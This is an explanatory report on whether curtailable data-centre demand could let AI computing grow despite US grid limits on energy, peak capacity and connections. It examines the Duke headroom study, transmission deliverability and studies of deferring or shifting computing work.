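# Can flexible electricity demand free AI scaling from grid power limits?

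## Energy, peak capacity and connection: three different power limits

A data centre houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies that train and run large AI models want far bigger data centres than earlier ones. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, led by OpenAI and SoftBank, will draw 1.2 gigawatts at full load, as much power as 313,000 typical American homes use, according to Works in Progress' magazine essay *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, and the grids cannot take on loads this large as fast as companies can build data centres.

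One proposal is for data centres to draw less from the grid in the few hours a year when it is strained, and in return use capacity that stands idle the rest of the time. Such a temporary cut is called a curtailment, whether the site slows its computers, moves work elsewhere or switches to its own generators and batteries. How much this could help depends on whether the grid is short of energy, peak capacity or connections, since people may call any of these a "power shortage".

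### Power and energy

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and a watt-hour measures how much it has used. A 10-watt bulb uses 10 watt-hours in an hour. Grid-scale units are the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts, and the terawatt-hour (TWh), a trillion watt-hours. A constant 1 GW load would use 8.76 TWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours.

Data centres do not run at full power all the time. Prokerala's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) cites figures from the consultancy Gartner that put the power demand of the world's data centres at 104 GW in 2025 and their consumption at 447 TWh. Drawing 104 GW all year would have used 911 TWh, so the average draw was only about half of 104 GW. Comparing a forecast in gigawatts with one in terawatt-hours therefore requires an assumption about how heavily data centres will be used.

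### Energy, peak capacity and connection

A grid is short of energy when its power plants cannot produce enough electricity over the whole year, regardless of when they run. This can happen during a drought in a country that relies on hydroelectric dams. Data centres have not brought the world near such a shortage. They used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. That was 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world consumed that year, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The agency expects world consumption to grow by 2,100 TWh by 2027, more than four times the growth it expects from data centres by 2030. Even the much steeper forecast in *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), from Bloomberg's energy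 research arm, BloombergNEF, puts data centres at 7% of world electricity in 2035.

The US is closer to its energy limit. Quartz (2026) reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, expects data centres to use 9% to 17% of American generation by 2030, more than double their present share. Gas plants that now run for only part of the year could supply some of that energy, but running them more would require buying more gas. The IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026).

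A grid can have plenty of energy over the year and still run short of capacity on one hot August afternoon. Supply has to match demand from one second to the next, and in each region of the US a balancing authority keeps the two equal. Storage helps, but today's batteries run down after a few hours (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Epoch AI). Most customers also don't use less when power is scarce, because they pay a fixed price. According to Works in Progress, the wholesale cost of the electricity for one dryer load can range from below zero to $20, while the household pays 64 cents every time. Utilities and generators therefore have to keep enough plants and lines for the highest hour of the year, plus a margin, and much of this equipment is little used the rest of the time. For half of 2024, 42% of the capacity on ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, went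 unused.

Load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, is the usual measure of how much generating capacity sits idle. Suppose a grid has a peak of 100 GW and an average of 55 GW, giving a load factor of 55%. A new customer drawing 5 GW around the clock would raise annual energy use by 9%, which the existing plants could supply in nearly every hour. It would also raise the peak to 105 GW, and the grid has no plants to supply the last 5 GW. But if the new customer switched off whenever everyone else drew more than 95 GW, the peak would stay at 100 GW. If that happened in 50 hours of the year, the customer would lose 0.6% of its running time.

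This arithmetic somewhat overstates the case, because idle capacity includes plants under repair and wind and solar farms without enough wind or sun. The load factor is also only an average, but the new customer's losses depend on how many hours come close to the peak. A grid with one sharp summer peak can therefore supply that customer with more power than a grid with the same load factor and a long, steady season of high demand.

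Peak capacity is already scarce in some places. PJM, the largest US grid, covers an area between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina. It holds auctions in which generators promise to be available when demand is high. Electricity suppliers there paid $14.7 billion for this capacity in 2025, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM still could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand.

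The third limit is connection, which can delay a site even where power plants and fuel are plentiful. Before a large user can draw power, it must go through an interconnection process, in which the grid operator or utility simulates power flows with the new load, identifies lines and transformers that would overload, estimates the cost of upgrading them and builds the upgrades. Works in Progress describes a first-come, first-served queue in which developers file speculative requests, or several for one project, to hold a place. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies of those behind it. The best-documented delays are for power plants, which join through a separate but similar queue. Their median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. For data centres, the evidence is the size of the backlog. In October 2025, data centres totalling 143.5 GW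 were seeking to connect to ERCOT, whose record demand was 85.9 GW.

Most of the projects in that backlog will never be built. The energy researcher Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls an announced data centre "a claim on power", which is different from consumption. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, the largest planned AI data centre that Epoch AI (2026) tracks, should have about a fifth of that, 2.3 GW, for its computing hardware alone by mid-2028.

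The gap between how fast data centres and power infrastructure can be built depends on whether planning time is counted. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a data centre can be running in two to three years, while power plants and lines take longer. BloombergNEF counts from the start of planning and estimates 5.3 years for the biggest cloud companies and 8.4 for everyone else, of which 3 and 5.7 years pass before construction begins. The remaining two to three years of construction agree with the IEA's figure. A quicker grid connection could save time in the years before construction, though developers spend those years on more than waiting for power.

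A data centre in Memphis shows that the connection limit is separate from the limits on energy and peak capacity. In 2024, the site, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid. Instead of waiting for the connection to be upgraded, xAI brought in 422 megawatts of gas turbines and ran the site partly off-grid for months.

### Firm and non-firm connections

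Interconnection studies usually simulate the grid under peak conditions. A data centre that the existing grid could supply for 8,700 hours of the year can therefore trigger years of building work because of the other 60. Whether the grid operator can curtail the data centre during those hours depends on the type of contract. A firm connection promises full power at all times except in emergencies. A non-firm connection lets the operator cut the customer's supply under agreed conditions, so in principle the operator can plan as if the customer were absent at the peak and skip or postpone the upgrade.

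Power plant developers have been able to choose between firm and non-firm service for years. ERCOT makes non-firm service the default for power plants, an approach called "connect and manage", and Works in Progress credits this for much of the speed of ERCOT's queue. Elsewhere in the US, developers still request firm service for 87% of the capacity in the queues, because a non-firm plant forfeits the payments for being available when demand is high. A data centre with non-firm service would instead give up computing time. The IEA now urges grid operators to explore non-firm connections for data centres, and to offer faster connection in return for demand response, meaning programmes that pay or oblige customers to use less power when the grid is strained.

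Curtailment helps with the three limits to very different degrees. It does almost nothing about a shortage of energy, since a site that switches off for a few dozen hours a year uses nearly as much as one that never does. It directly eases a shortage of peak capacity. It speeds up a slow connection only if the grid operator changes its procedure, by studying the flexible site under the conditions in which it will run and connecting it before the upgrades are finished.

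### What AI uses power for, and how much

Training, the process by which a model learns patterns from data, now takes around 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for a leading model. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Experiments, failed attempts and models that companies never release take several times as much computing as the final run. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development.

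After training, a model also uses energy to answer its users, which engineers call inference. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in 10 seconds. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can use hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text reply, according to the IEA. The mix of experiments and inference affects flexibility because a company can postpone an experiment more easily than a reply to a paying customer.

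The most cited estimate of AI's total power demand comes from Epoch AI, which estimated that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI multiplied the number of each chip sold by the five largest makers by its rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. The multiplier fits a finding in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* that chips account for only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. The estimate is a ceiling because it assumes that every chip sold is running at full power at the same moment. Part of the sales figure for the last quarter is extrapolated.

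Gartner's forecast allows a rough check on Epoch AI's figure. Gartner expects data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026 and AI servers to account for 31% of that, or an average of 20 GW over the year. That may leave out cooling, and the stock of chips has grown since Epoch AI's count, so the two figures are compatible, but neither can be used to confirm the other.

For 2030, Ostrovsky extends the trend and finds that AI data centres in the US alone could demand 100 GW, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025. Forecasters have been raising such numbers quickly. An August 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute had put American AI capacity at about 5 GW then and more than 50 GW by 2030, as the American Public Power Association summarised it. (The 5 GW is hard to square with 30 GW worldwide four months later, unless the two counts measure different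 things.) BloombergNEF raised its own 2030 forecast by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026. The main current figures are these:

| Forecaster | What the figure covers | Recent level | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI chips worldwide, at full power | 30 GW (end of 2025) | |
| Ostrovsky | AI data centres in the US, on trend | | up to 100 GW |
| BloombergNEF | all data centres in the US | | 118 GW |
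| 451 Research, in Quartz | grid power for all US data centres | 75.8 GW (2026) | 134.4 GW |
| Gartner, in Prokerala | all data centres worldwide | 447 TWh (2025) | over 1,200 TWh |
| IEA, in Kitson | all data centres worldwide | about half the 2030 level | about 1,000 TWh |

The IEA row is the newest, from its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, and it is hard to reconcile with Ostrovsky's. If American AI data centres drew 100 GW continuously, they would use 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all data centres worldwide to use. Some of the difference arises because machines run below full power, and the rest comes from the forecasting methods. The IEA allows for delays in grid connections, equipment and chips, and said in April 2026 that these had made the faster near-term scenarios less likely. A trend line reflects only the delays that have already slowed it. Part of the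 gap between the two forecasts is therefore growth that would happen only if someone found a way past the bottlenecks.

Construction is under way. The IEA counts 93 large "AI factories", data centres built specifically for AI, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*).

### The argument for flexibility, premise by premise

The hope that flexible demand could speed up AI rests on a chain of six claims:

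- Spare capacity: existing grids could serve much more load outside their peak hours.
- Delivery: that capacity reaches the places where AI companies need it, through lines and substations with room to spare.
- Dependability: AI data centres can cut their power when the grid needs it, by a known amount and for as long as necessary.
- Faster connection: grid operators will connect a site sooner if it accepts being cut.
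- Binding power: power is what holds computing back now, so that loosening some other limit, such as the supply of chips, would change nothing.
- Capability: more computing sooner brings more capable AI sooner.

Public discussion has mostly concerned spare capacity. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could find 76 GW if data centres gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption, and adds that "if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it". The remark is fair, and it leads to the later claims in the list, each of which holds to some degree but can reduce what the one before it delivers. Spare capacity is of little use to a developer if it is in the wrong county, or if the grid operator doesn't trust the data centre's promise to switch off.

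Informed people disagree openly about whether power is the binding limit on AI. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have all described electricity as a limit. Ostrovsky replies that energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips will probably find a way to pay for power, if necessary from its own turbines. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects it to last at least through 2027. While chips are scarcer than power, a company that connects a data center to the grid sooner would lack the chips to fill it.

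Two other ways to get more computing don't require data centres to shed load on request or the grid operator to agree to it. Distributed training trains one model across several distant sites, so a company can use modest pockets of grid capacity when no single site could power the whole run. More efficient chips or algorithms get more computing, or more use out of the same computing, from each watt-hour. Both approaches still depend on the claims about capability and about power being the binding limit. If chips or money are the real limit, spreading the work over more sites will not increase the total computing.

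## How much load the grid could take if it were sometimes cut

The 76 GW that Ostrovsky cites comes from *Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 study by Norris, Profeta and two colleagues at Duke University. They calculated how many gigawatts of new load the largest American grids could serve with their existing capacity if the new customers accepted cuts when demand is high. They call this curtailment-enabled headroom. The study is still central to the American debate about flexible data centres, although people often quote its figures without the definitions behind them.

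### How the study measures headroom

The researchers started from federal records of hourly electricity use in 22 balancing authorities from January 2016 to December 2024. These authorities account for 95% of peak demand in the contiguous United States. Seven are regional markets such as PJM and ERCOT, and the others are mostly large utilities in the Southeast and the West. The researchers filled gaps in the records from neighbouring hours and replaced values that looked like reporting errors.

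To estimate how much each grid can supply, they took the highest demand it had met in any summer of the nine years, and the highest in any winter, rather than adding up its power plants. They treated these two peaks as thresholds that total demand must not cross. The summer threshold also applies in April, May, September and October, and the winter one in November and March. They reasoned that planners have prepared the grid to serve its peak, so if it delivered 100 GW on one August afternoon, it can do so on another.

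To every hour of the record they then added a new load, *L*, that never varies. Where existing demand plus *L* exceeds the threshold, the new load has to give up the difference:

cut in an hour = max(0, demand + *L* − threshold)

The curtailment rate compares the energy lost to these cuts with the energy that the new load would use if it ran flat out all year:

curtailment rate = sum of the year's hourly cuts ÷ (8,760 × *L*)

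The researchers computed this rate for each of the nine years and took the average.

If the "room" in an hour is the threshold minus existing demand, dividing the cut by *L* shows that the new load must give up a share of 1 − room/*L*, or nothing if the room is larger than *L*. When existing demand is at the threshold there is no room, so the new load must switch off completely, whatever its size. In other hours with a cut, the share rises with *L*, so a larger load always has a higher curtailment rate and each rate corresponds to exactly one size of load. The researchers chose rates of 0.25%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, and used a standard root-finding program to find the matching *L* for each grid and rate.

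### A worked example

Suppose a grid has a threshold of 100 GW and a company wants to add a constant load of 10 GW. Existing demand reaches 100, 97, 95, 92 and 90 GW in the five busiest hours of the year and stays below 90 GW in all the others.

| Existing demand | Room under the threshold | Cut to the 10 GW load |
|---|---|---|
| 100 GW | 0 GW | 10 GW |
| 97 GW | 3 GW | 7 GW |
| 95 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW |
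| 92 GW | 8 GW | 2 GW |
| 90 GW | 10 GW | 0 GW |

The cuts add up to 24 GWh. At full power all year, the new load would use 10 GW × 8,760 hours = 87,600 GWh, so the curtailment rate is 0.027%. The load has to reduce its use in four hours of the year and shut down completely in only one of them.

If the new load doubles to 20 GW, the same five hours need cuts of 20, 17, 15, 12 and 10 GW, a total of 74 GWh, and every hour when existing demand is between 80 and 90 GW now needs a cut as well. The lost energy more than triples because the larger load no longer fits into hours that had room for the smaller one.

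In this example the average cut is 6 GW, or 60% of the 10 GW load. On real grids the average cut is a much smaller share of the load, because demand exceeds the limit by a little far more often than by a lot.

### What the study found

At a curtailment rate of 0.25%, the 22 grids together had 76 GW of headroom, about 10% of the country's peak demand. The hours and durations in this table are averages across the grids. The average depth is calculated from the other columns as the curtailment rate times 8,760 hours, divided by the number of hours with some cut.

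| Curtailment rate | Headroom | Hours a year with some cut | Of those, hours that keep at least half the load | Average length of a cut | Average depth of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 73 | 1.7 hours | 26% |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 155 | 2.1 hours | 25% |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 323 | 2.5 hours | 24% |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 1,644 | 4.5 hours | 24% |

The lower rates resemble what some large customers already accept. Two Californian utilities run programmes that let them interrupt a customer's supply for up to 180 hours a year, close to the 177 hours in the table's second row. But at the 5% rate, the new load would face some cut in a fifth of all hours.

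Adding 76 GW of load that can switch off on request would, however, more than double the capacity registered in American demand response programmes. In 2023, these programmes had 33 GW registered in wholesale markets and 31 GW with retail utilities, and some customers may appear in both counts. Data centres have rarely taken part. Norris and colleagues attribute this to modest payments and to contracts that penalise data centres for going offline.

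Running 76 GW of new load for a year, less the 0.25% that is cut, would take about 660 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. The calculation does not cover whether the plants could get the fuel.

Five grids hold about 60% of the headroom at the 0.5% rate:

| Grid | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 13.3 GW | 17.8 GW | 23.6 GW |
| MISO (much of the Midwest, down to Louisiana) | 11.6 GW | 14.8 GW | 18.5 GW |
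| ERCOT | 6.5 GW | 10.0 GW | 14.7 GW |
| SPP (the Great Plains) | 7.7 GW | 9.7 GW | 12.0 GW |
| Southern Company (Georgia, Alabama, Mississippi) | 6.4 GW | 7.7 GW | 9.3 GW |
| CAISO (most of California) | 4.2 GW | 5.0 GW | 5.9 GW |
| The other 16 | 26 GW | 33 GW | 42 GW |

Even at 1%, the headroom in Texas is only about a tenth of the backlog of data centres seeking a connection there.

Size explains much of this ranking. To compare grids of different sizes, the researchers divided each grid's headroom by its peak demand and compared the result with its load factor. Over the nine years, load factors ranged from 43% to 61% and averaged 53%. Grids with a low load factor in the season when most cuts fell had more headroom for their size. Load factor accounts for 86% of the variation between grids at the 5% rate but 48% at the 0.5% rate, where only the hours closest to the peak matter.

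The season of the cuts varies too. For Arizona Public Service, a utility in the desert Southwest, 92% of the cuts fall in summer. For California, 92% fall in winter, even though the state uses the most power on hot days. Its winter demand averages 76% of its winter peak, so it is not far below the winter threshold for much of the season. The winter result looks partly like a product of the method, because a threshold based on past winter demand doesn't count the additional plants that serve California's summer peak. Those plants still exist in January, although some are under repair and the solar farms produce less.

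### Why 0.25% does not mean 22 hours

In the study, the energy a data centre loses to cuts equals 21.9 hours at full load, or 0.25% of the 8,760 hours in a year. That loss is spread over 85 hours, so the average cut takes away about a quarter of the load. The load keeps at least half its power in 73 of the 85 hours and at least 90% in 24 of them. The cuts last 1.7 hours on average, which implies roughly 50 separate cuts a year.

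In Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*, Norris compares the 0.25% rate to losing 90% of a single day, then explains that the cuts would be spread over 85 hours and mostly be partial. *Three Key Takeaways* (2025), a summary from Duke's Nicholas Institute, which published the study, gives an average curtailment time of "about two hours" at the 0.5% rate, which is the length of a single cut. T&D World's *New Study Highlights Opportunities to Accommodate Load Growth in U.S. Power Systems* reports this as approximately two hours per year, but the study's figure is 177 hours per year.

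The figures also describe all the new load on a grid combined. To cut that load by a quarter, the operator could ask every site to reduce its power use by a quarter, or ask a quarter of the sites to shut down. If the operator rotated the shutdowns fairly, each site would be completely off for about 22 hours a year. The study does not choose between these arrangements, though they would suit different customers, because slowing every computer a little is a different technical task from stopping them all for an afternoon.

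Under any arrangement, the formula requires cutting all the new load in the worst hours. A later study, *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026), found the same with a more detailed model, which simulated hour by hour how power plants, batteries and lines between 16 American regions would operate as new load arrived. Its energy totals are close to Duke's. In the simulation, 75 GW of new load, placed where it fits best, lost 0.2% of its energy over 62 hours a year, against 0.25% and 85 hours for Duke's 76 GW. But 88% of the regions needed a cut deeper than 90% in at least one hour. The cuts were also fewer and longer, at about 17 a year averaging four hours each, and one in the worst region lasted 15 hours.

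This changes what a data centre would have to install. Norris told Latitude Media that two-hour cuts suit ordinary lithium-ion batteries, especially if the battery doesn't have to cover the data centre's full load. Such a battery could handle the average cut, but in the deepest hours a site with a battery for half its load would have to shut down the rest, and in a long event the battery would run out. A contract that states only an annual percentage doesn't specify how deep or long the cuts can be. Johnson and colleagues point out that 0.25% could mean one full outage of 22 hours or 175 hours of 12.5% cuts.

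### What the calculation leaves out

Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and write that it "cannot be taken as an accurate estimate of the load" that grids could add. They list factors they left out, some of which would lower the headroom and some of which would raise it.

The largest omission on the first side is the transmission network. The calculation represents each balancing authority as a single number for each hour, so it ignores the limits of individual lines. A flexible data centre could keep the whole region under its peak and still overload the line that feeds it. The calculation also treats each year separately. According to *Shift or curtail?* (2026), a later modelling paper, it therefore cannot show when utilities would otherwise have built the capacity that flexibility defers. Several later studies that model the network or the construction of new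 capacity find less headroom.

The study also leaves out how long power plants take to change their output. Many take hours to start, and once running they have to stay on for a minimum period. If the new load is slow to cut its use when asked, the operator has to hold other reserves until the cut takes effect. A very large site that drops off suddenly can also disturb the voltage on nearby lines.

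A grid can run short at times other than its peak. The thresholds work if shortages happen when demand is highest, but solar power has made that assumption less safe. When demand in ERCOT reached a record 91.1 GW at six in the evening on July 22, 2026, solar farms were supplying 32% of the power, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). That is about 29 GW, which is gone after sunset. If demand has fallen by only 15 GW by then, the grid is closer to a shortage than it was at the peak, but the Duke formula would show 15 GW of room for new load. The study can also overstate the room in spring and autumn, because it applies the full summer threshold when operators have taken plants offline for maintenance.

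Averaging over nine years probably makes the result too optimistic as well, at least where demand has been growing. Texas demand was lower in 2016 than in 2024, so the early years need few cuts and lower the average. A data centre that connects now would face demand like that of the later years.

On the other hand, Norris and colleagues say the true headroom may be larger because their study leaves out reserve margins, the extra capacity that utilities keep above the highest demand they expect. A grid with a record demand of 100 GW may have plants for 115 GW, but the study counts only 100. Two smaller factors could also make the headroom estimate too low. If some of the high readings that Norris and colleagues deleted as errors were genuine, the thresholds should be higher. And a new load that sometimes draws less than its maximum would need fewer gigawatt-hours of cuts than the constant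 load in the study. But as they noted in webinar slides, such a load also uses less energy over the year, so the cuts can be a larger percentage of what it uses.

How much new load the reserves can support depends on whether a grid has any to spare. Reserves cover broken plants and extreme weather, so new load that uses them makes a blackout more likely. PJM, where Duke found the most headroom, no longer has enough by its own standard. According to *PJM's Summer Search* by the consultancy Energy GPS, its latest auction left it 6.8 GW short, with a reserve margin near 14.7%, in the third straight delivery year with a shortfall. Johnson and colleagues assume that every region's reserves were exactly sufficient in 2024, so they count no spare reserves toward new load.

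Events since the study show how uncertain the thresholds are. PJM's list of its six highest summer peaks, published in February (PJM, 2026), includes two days from June 2025 and none from 2016 to 2024. Demand on PJM's grid has therefore already passed the summer threshold that Duke used, and it rose higher still on July 2, 2026. PJM's *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) gives a preliminary peak of 162.7 GW for that day. Adding back the power that customers in demand response programmes gave up brings the peak to 168.2 GW, an all-time record (Micek, 2026, for S&P Global).

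PJM met the demand without a blackout, so it had more capacity than the threshold implied, which could be read as support for the study. However, it did so under emergency federal orders on emissions and backup generation, and with an above-average share of its power plants out of action. Because the study's threshold is the highest demand on record, repeating the calculation with the 2026 data would raise the threshold and could show more headroom, even though the heat wave added no power plants.

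### Each gigawatt of headroom can serve only one customer

The study adds one block of new load to a grid that otherwise stays as it was between 2016 and 2024. In practice, other demand grows at the same time, and Utility Dive, a trade publication, mentions factories, electric vehicles and heat pumps among the loads that could use the same capacity. Customers who accept cuts take a share of the headroom, while those who don't reduce it by more, because the grid has to serve their peak demand first and fit the flexible load into what is left.

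In the worked example, suppose ordinary demand grows by 3 GW in every hour while the grid's capacity stays at 100 GW. Demand in the five busiest hours is then 103, 100, 98, 95 and 93 GW. In the first, the 10 GW data centre switches off completely and the grid is still 3 GW short. Over the five hours the data centre loses 36 GWh instead of 24, and it also loses power in some hours that needed no cut before, so 3% growth in ordinary demand raises its losses by at least half.

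Forecast demand growth could use up much of this headroom. Norris and colleagues cite a forecast by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the country's wholesale power markets, that peak demand will rise by 128 GW by 2029. They also cite estimates that data centres would account for as much as 65 GW of growth over that period. If both are right, about half the growth would come from other customers. Total growth would be about as large as the headroom at a 1% curtailment rate, and most of it would come from customers who expect firm service. Peak demand in the 48 contiguous states rose by 14 GW between July 2024 and July 2025, according to the EIA's *U.S. electricity peak demand set new records twice in July* (2025), though hot weather explains some of that rise. Johnson and colleagues also leave out this competing growth, which is one reason they describe their headroom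 figures as upper bounds.

New power plants and lines can replace the headroom that growth uses up, so how long the headroom lasts depends on how fast utilities build. Norris told Mother Jones (2025) that the industry can finish only a limited set of upgrades in a given period and that flexibility "can buy us some time". In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a talk to electricity consumers in New England, he described flexibility as a bridge until new transmission lines and power plants are available. Some of the study's admirers have claimed more. Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Latitude Media that the flexibility of data centres "could be the whole ballgame".

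Data centres also compete with one another for this headroom. If American AI data centres reached Ostrovsky's 100 GW by 2030, they would use all of it at the 0.5% rate. Johnson and colleagues report that an alliance including Google and Nvidia now promotes a figure of roughly 100 GW for flexible load. (Norris has since taken an energy policy job at Google, according to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*.) Each company's project would fit within 100 GW on its own, but it would have to share that space with every other project in the queue.

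Each company that came later would get worse terms. In the study, 76 GW of new load loses about 1,660 GWh a year, and 98 GW loses about 4,290 GWh. If the first 76 GW had contracts that capped their losses at 0.25%, the next 22 GW would have to absorb the whole difference. They would lose 1.4% of their energy, equivalent to 120 hours of complete shutdown a year, compared with 22 hours for the first 76 GW. The next 28 GW, which bring the total to 126 GW, would lose about 2.8%.

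## Whether the spare capacity reaches the sites that need it

The Duke calculation leaves out individual power lines, so it treats 10 GW of spare capacity in PJM as available anywhere in PJM. But a data centre connects to one substation and can draw only what the surrounding lines and transformers can carry, a condition engineers call deliverability.

### How one failed line sets the limit

Electricity spreads over every available path between a power plant and a customer, so a new load changes the flow on lines many miles away. Each line and transformer has a rating and overheats if it carries more than that for long.

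Operators also have to keep the grid running if any single line, transformer or generator fails without warning, a rule known as N-1. When a line fails, its power shifts at once to the remaining lines, each of which picks up a share that depends on the layout of the network:

flow after a failure = normal flow + share × flow on the failed line

Every line therefore needs enough unused room for the worst single failure, and this room looks like spare capacity on an ordinary day.

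Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center*, measured the rule's effect on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. They calculated the largest data centre that could connect at each of two points, first with every line working and then with the requirement that the grid survive the loss of any one of 38 lines. Site A is in the area where those lines run, and site B is outside it. In the flexible cases, a fifth of the computing could wait up to six hours.

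| Site | Flexible? | All lines working | Any one of 38 lines may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 5,088 MW | 3,804 MW |
| A | Yes | 6,152 MW | 4,737 MW |
| B | No | 5,299 MW | 4,739 MW |
| B | Yes | 6,166 MW | 5,611 MW |

The two flexible sites differ by only 14 MW with all lines working, but by 874 MW under the N-1 rule. The line that limits site A normally carries 336 MW, which is 56% of its 600 MW rating, but if a certain other line fails, another 264 MW shifts onto the limiting line and fills it. Site B's critical line already carries 584 MW in normal operation, and a failure elsewhere adds the last 16 MW.

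Flexible computing raised the N-1 limit by 24.5% at site A and 18.4% at site B. The most constrained hour was 8 p.m. on November 7, when a larger data centre that postponed some of its work could draw no more power than a smaller one that postponed nothing. The larger one did the postponed work between midnight and 2 a.m. Allowing delays of up to four hours gave 91% of the benefit of allowing six. The grid is artificial, so the pattern is more informative than the exact megawatt figures. In this case, flexibility added capacity at both sites but did not bring the worse site up to the level of the better one.

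### Six real sites in one utility's territory

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a real network. The study comes from Princeton University's ZERO Lab and two companies, Camus and encoord, which sell software for planning flexible connections. Google funded the study and reviewed it before publication.

An unnamed utility in PJM supplied its transmission planning model and hourly network measurements. The researchers added a 500 MW data centre at each of six substations, one at a time, and simulated all 8,760 hours of a year. For each hour, they found the cheapest secure way to run the power plants, then simulated the loss of each generator and each major line and transformer. If a loss caused a problem, they reran the hour with new limits. If the grid still couldn't meet all the demand, they cut the data centre's power by the shortfall.

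Two sites, both close to the utility's 500-kilovolt lines, needed no cuts. The other four did. (The animal names disguise the locations.)

| Site | Power available in every hour | Hours a year with a cut | Deepest cut | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |

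The second and fourth columns add up to 435 MW, because the researchers assumed that a 500 MW data centre never draws more than 87% of its rated power. All six sites lie within about 125 miles of one another, so the Duke method would treat them as identical. With a firm connection, Hare could use only 154 MW until the utility built new lines. If Hare accepted cuts in 0.4% of hours, it could run at full size.

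This is encouraging for flexible connections, since line limits were common but rarely lasted long. However, the sample is six sites from one utility, and the researchers caution that other sites may need more cuts. When they added all six data centres at once, at 700 MW each, the hours with a cut ranged from 4 to 166 depending on the site. They think this is because congestion falls on a few lines, which the sites then have to share.

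The study's best-known result is that such a site could reach full power three to five years sooner. That figure is the difference between two assumed timelines. The study assumes two years to build a data centre and an ordinary connection, about five for new power plants to get through PJM's queue, and five to seven for major transmission work. A site that avoids both waits opens in year two instead of years five to seven. At the two sites without line limits, the whole gain comes from avoiding the wait for power plants. The study simulates the cuts, but it can't show that a utility would agree to the arrangement.

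Flexibility alone doesn't let a data centre avoid the wait for power plants. The study assumes that PJM has no spare generating capacity, so each data centre has to pay for enough to cover the load it won't cut. The researchers estimate that one site could obtain 158 MW of capacity from outside suppliers within two years. Most of it would come from 2,000 MW of solar farms, which count for only 118 MW because PJM expects little power from them in the hours when it is most likely to run short. The 158 MW is enough for Hare, but Koala, the site with the better grid connection, has 326 MW to cover and would also need 202 MW of gas generators on site.

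### Delaying work, moving work and changing the network

A company can respond to a crowded line by delaying work or by moving it to a data centre elsewhere. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *To Defer or To Shift*, compared the two in a model that decides how much generation to build and then runs the grid hour by hour within its line limits. Work that can wait goes into a backlog:

backlog after an hour = backlog before it + work arriving − work done

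Each job must finish by its deadline. Work that can move goes from one site to another within the same hour, so the total across sites stays the same.

In a 240-point model of the western US grid, delaying work reduced costs, but allowing delays of more than three hours saved almost nothing more. Moving work helped most when lines were congested. In the most extreme case, on a small 14-point grid where data centres used 1.5 times as much power as all other users combined, letting 60% of their load move reduced the need for new generation by more than 21%.

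Flexibility did not always mean fewer power plants. On the small grid with its normal line capacity, total costs were 3.5% lower in one case, but investment was 7.1% higher. Chen and Zheng explain that moving work can open up cheap generation that congestion had blocked, making more of it worth building. With 20% more line capacity, additional flexibility steadily reduced the amount of new generation built.

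Moving work between data centres can also make the grid more expensive to run. In *Grid Operational Benefit Analysis of Data Center Spatial Flexibility* (2025), three data centres with a combined demand of 1,450 MW overloaded lines on a 73-point test grid. Letting half of this load move between them removed every overload but raised the grid's operating cost.

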